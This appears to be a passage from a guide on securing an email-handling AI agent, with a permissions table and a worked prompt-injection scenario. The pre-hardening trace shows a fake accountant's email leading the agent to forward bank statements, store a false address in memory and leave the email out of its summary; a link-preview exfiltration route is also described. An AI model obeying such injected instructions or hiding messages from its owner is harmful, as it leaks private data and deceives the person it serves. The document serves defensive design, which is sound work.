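| Mailbox | Read, send and delete | Read new messages and save drafts | Automatic replies and tidying |
| Shell | Any command, without approval | None | Repairs and new tools on request |
| Files | Everything the owner's account can open | One folder in a sandbox | Automatic attachments |
| Internet | Any address | The mail service, model provider and Telegram | Looking up links and facts |
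| Mail credential | In a file the agent can read | Held by a separate program | A simpler setup |
| Telegram | Any chat the bot can reach | The owner's chat only | Messages to other people |
| Long-term memory | The agent writes freely | The agent proposes and the owner approves | Learning without supervision |
| Schedule and settings | The agent can change some of them | Only the owner can change them | Changes by chat |

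The mailbox row can't be implemented with a setting alone, because Gmail's permission for creating drafts also allows sending. A small separate program, often called a broker, can hold the credential and offer the agent only two functions: reading a new message and saving a draft. An owner who uses OpenShell with enforcement on could instead write rules that allow requests to create drafts but block requests to send them.

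Suppose a stranger sends an email posing as the owner's accountant. The stranger gives a new address for tax papers, asks the assistant to forward recent bank statements there, and tells it to leave the email out of the summary. A strong model may well refuse to forward the statements, but in both versions of the trace, the email fools the model.

In the version before hardening, the attack goes as follows:

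1. The hourly run puts the email into the same context as the owner's rules and the other new messages.
2. The model searches the mailbox for bank statements and sends them to the stranger.
3. It saves the false address in long-term memory.
4. It writes a normal summary that doesn't mention the email.
5. A week later, the owner asks it to send the tax papers to the accountant, and the model uses the false address.

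The hardened version handles the same email differently:

1. The broker passes the email to a reading model that has no tools and sees no other messages. The model returns a short summary and any request or deadline.
2. Ordinary code adds the real sender's address and marks it as unknown. It lists every new message by sender and subject, so the model can't remove one from the report.
3. A separate model call drafts a reply from this conversation alone. Code sets the recipient to the sender and allows no attachments. The bank statements never enter the context, so the draft can't contain them.
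4. The false address goes into the approval queue with its source attached. The agent can't use it for tax papers, because code takes recipients for private documents only from a contact list that the owner maintains.
5. The owner receives the report on Telegram and finds the draft in the mailbox. Nothing goes to the stranger unless the owner sends it.

The program should also remove links from the report or turn link previews off. Messaging apps often load a link to show a preview, so an attacker could try to make the model put private text into a link that sends the text to the attacker's server when loaded.

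The stranger can still deceive the owner. The reading model may describe the email as a routine update, and a busy owner may overlook the warning about the unknown sender and approve the new address. Calling the accountant on the old number would catch this. Software can also require a second confirmation for changes to the contact list. These changes should be rare enough that the owner still reads the prompt.

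Hardening also makes the drafts less useful. If a client asks when the owner is free next week, the agent can't check the calendar, so the owner has to fill in the answer. The owner could have code add a list of free hours to each draft request without revealing the appointments. A hostile email could then make the draft reveal those hours, but the owner would see them before sending the reply.

Each measure in this setup has support from a separate test or from its design, but their combined success rate is unknown. The strongest measures limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on how often it falls for malicious instructions. An agent without a way to send mail can't forward the bank statements, however persuasive the email is, unless an attacker finds a flaw in the broker or the sandbox. With this setup, an owner who receives 20 emails a day that need answers has to read and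 send 20 drafts.
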